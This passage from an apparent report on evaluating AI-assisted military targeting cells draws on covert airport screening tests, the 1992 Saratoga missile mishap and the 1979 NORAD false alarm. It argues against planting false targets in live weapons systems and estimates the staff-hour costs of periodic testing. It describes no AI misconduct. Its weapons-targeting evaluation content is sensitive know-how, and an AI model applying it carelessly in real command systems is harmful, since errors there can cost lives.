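Airports also run covert tests in which people try to carry forbidden items through a checkpoint. When a contractor repeated tests that local staff had run at 40 American airports, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. An army would probably have the same problem in a headquarters where everyone knows everyone else.

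Tests by outsiders have produced much worse results. Roth (2016), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate that the results of covert tests in 2015 were "troubling and disappointing". DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reported weaknesses in screeners' performance and their equipment. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported that a source, when asked whether the failure rate in that round was 80 per cent, replied, "You are in the ballpark."

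These failures are not directly comparable with the European airport's 88 per cent, because the covert tests covered equipment and procedures as well as screeners. That wider scope makes them relevant to a chain of command, where an analyst could catch nearly every planted label while the cell as a whole still approved bad strikes.

### False targets in a live command post

A false target in a command system can do harm, unlike a false gun in an X-ray image of a bag, because the target has real coordinates and there may be people there.

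In October 1992, an officer on the US Navy aircraft carrier USS Saratoga started a simulated missile attack on allied ships at short notice during a NATO exercise, according to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*. Supervisors woke the missile crew late at night. Nobody told the operator who relayed orders to the launcher that it was a drill. When one of the launcher crew asked him, "Is this the real thing?", he said it was, without checking with his superiors. The crew fired two live missiles, which killed five Turkish sailors. The ship's control room had earned above-average grades before the deployment, and one inspector had ranked it first among the carriers he had seen.

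Test data can also enter a live system by accident. On 9 November 1979, simulated data got into the computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and produced false signs of a mass raid. The National Security Archive traces the alarm to software that simulated a Soviet attack, and rejects the common story that somebody loaded the wrong tape. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the remedy was to develop and test software at a site separate from the live system.

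AI agents would make such accidents harder to contain, because an agent could store a false target in its memory or pass it to another headquarters before anyone withdrew it. Even if the software removed every false target in time, staff who knew about the tests might dismiss a real launcher as part of a test.

An army should never plant false targets in a system that can direct weapons. It might plant them in an analyst's separate labelling queue, if the software withdrew each one as soon as the analyst answered and none reached the targeting officer, but that would test only the analyst. To check the rest of the chain during operations, a second team could review a random sample of approved strikes, which would reveal more than the approval rate does.

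Simulation between operations is a better way to test the whole cell, since members can approve a terrible strike without hurting anyone. The US Army wants its next command system to include a simulation tool. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a West Point prototype that copies positions and routes from soldiers' digital maps into a simulator. So far the prototype has moved a simulated squad along a planned route, with no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. It tests plans rather than people, and a study of its effect on leaders' workload is still to come. But a similar link could load last week's real situation into a separate copy of the example cell's software, where evaluators could safely plant errors.

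People who know they are being tested are more suspicious than usual, and simulation can't remove that, but short sessions at the end of ordinary night shifts would at least include real fatigue. The cell should use separate terminals with no connection to weapons, and everyone should know it is an exercise, even if they don't know which items are false.

### Retesting only what changed

Frequent testing takes a lot of time from people who have other work to do. The plan for the example cell uses 16 people for ten hours each, or 160 staff hours, not counting controllers and observers. Repeating it every month would take 1,920 hours a year. Monthly testing would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of giving users new commercial models within 30 days of release.

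Testers can save work by retesting only what changed. If the commander changes but the software doesn't, there is little reason to repeat thousands of image tests. Richard and colleagues suggest rules for deciding which evidence still holds after an update. They also suggest plans that authorise a limited range of changes in advance, as American regulators already allow for medical devices. A new map colour might need no test, while a new vision model would need at least an accuracy test.

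Changing one part of the cell can affect how the other parts perform. In an earlier example, a more accurate model led the cell to check less carefully and approve more wrong strikes. Engineers who retested only the model would have reported an improvement. Every significant change should therefore be followed by short tests of both the changed part and the whole cell.

An army could run the full plan once a year and, after each of the other 11 monthly updates, give one cell of four people a two-hour session. This would take 248 hours of staff time a year, about an eighth of the time needed for monthly full tests. The short sessions would detect only large declines. With four planted errors in each session, a cell that had started missing half of all errors would have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all four, while a cell that missed a fifth would have a 41 per cent chance.

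Pooling results from several sessions would give a more precise figure, but only if the software and staff stayed much the same. An army that changes its software every month may never collect enough evidence about any one version. It could instead install routine updates every three months, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. Four full tests a year would take 640 hours, and each result would apply to software the cell was still using.
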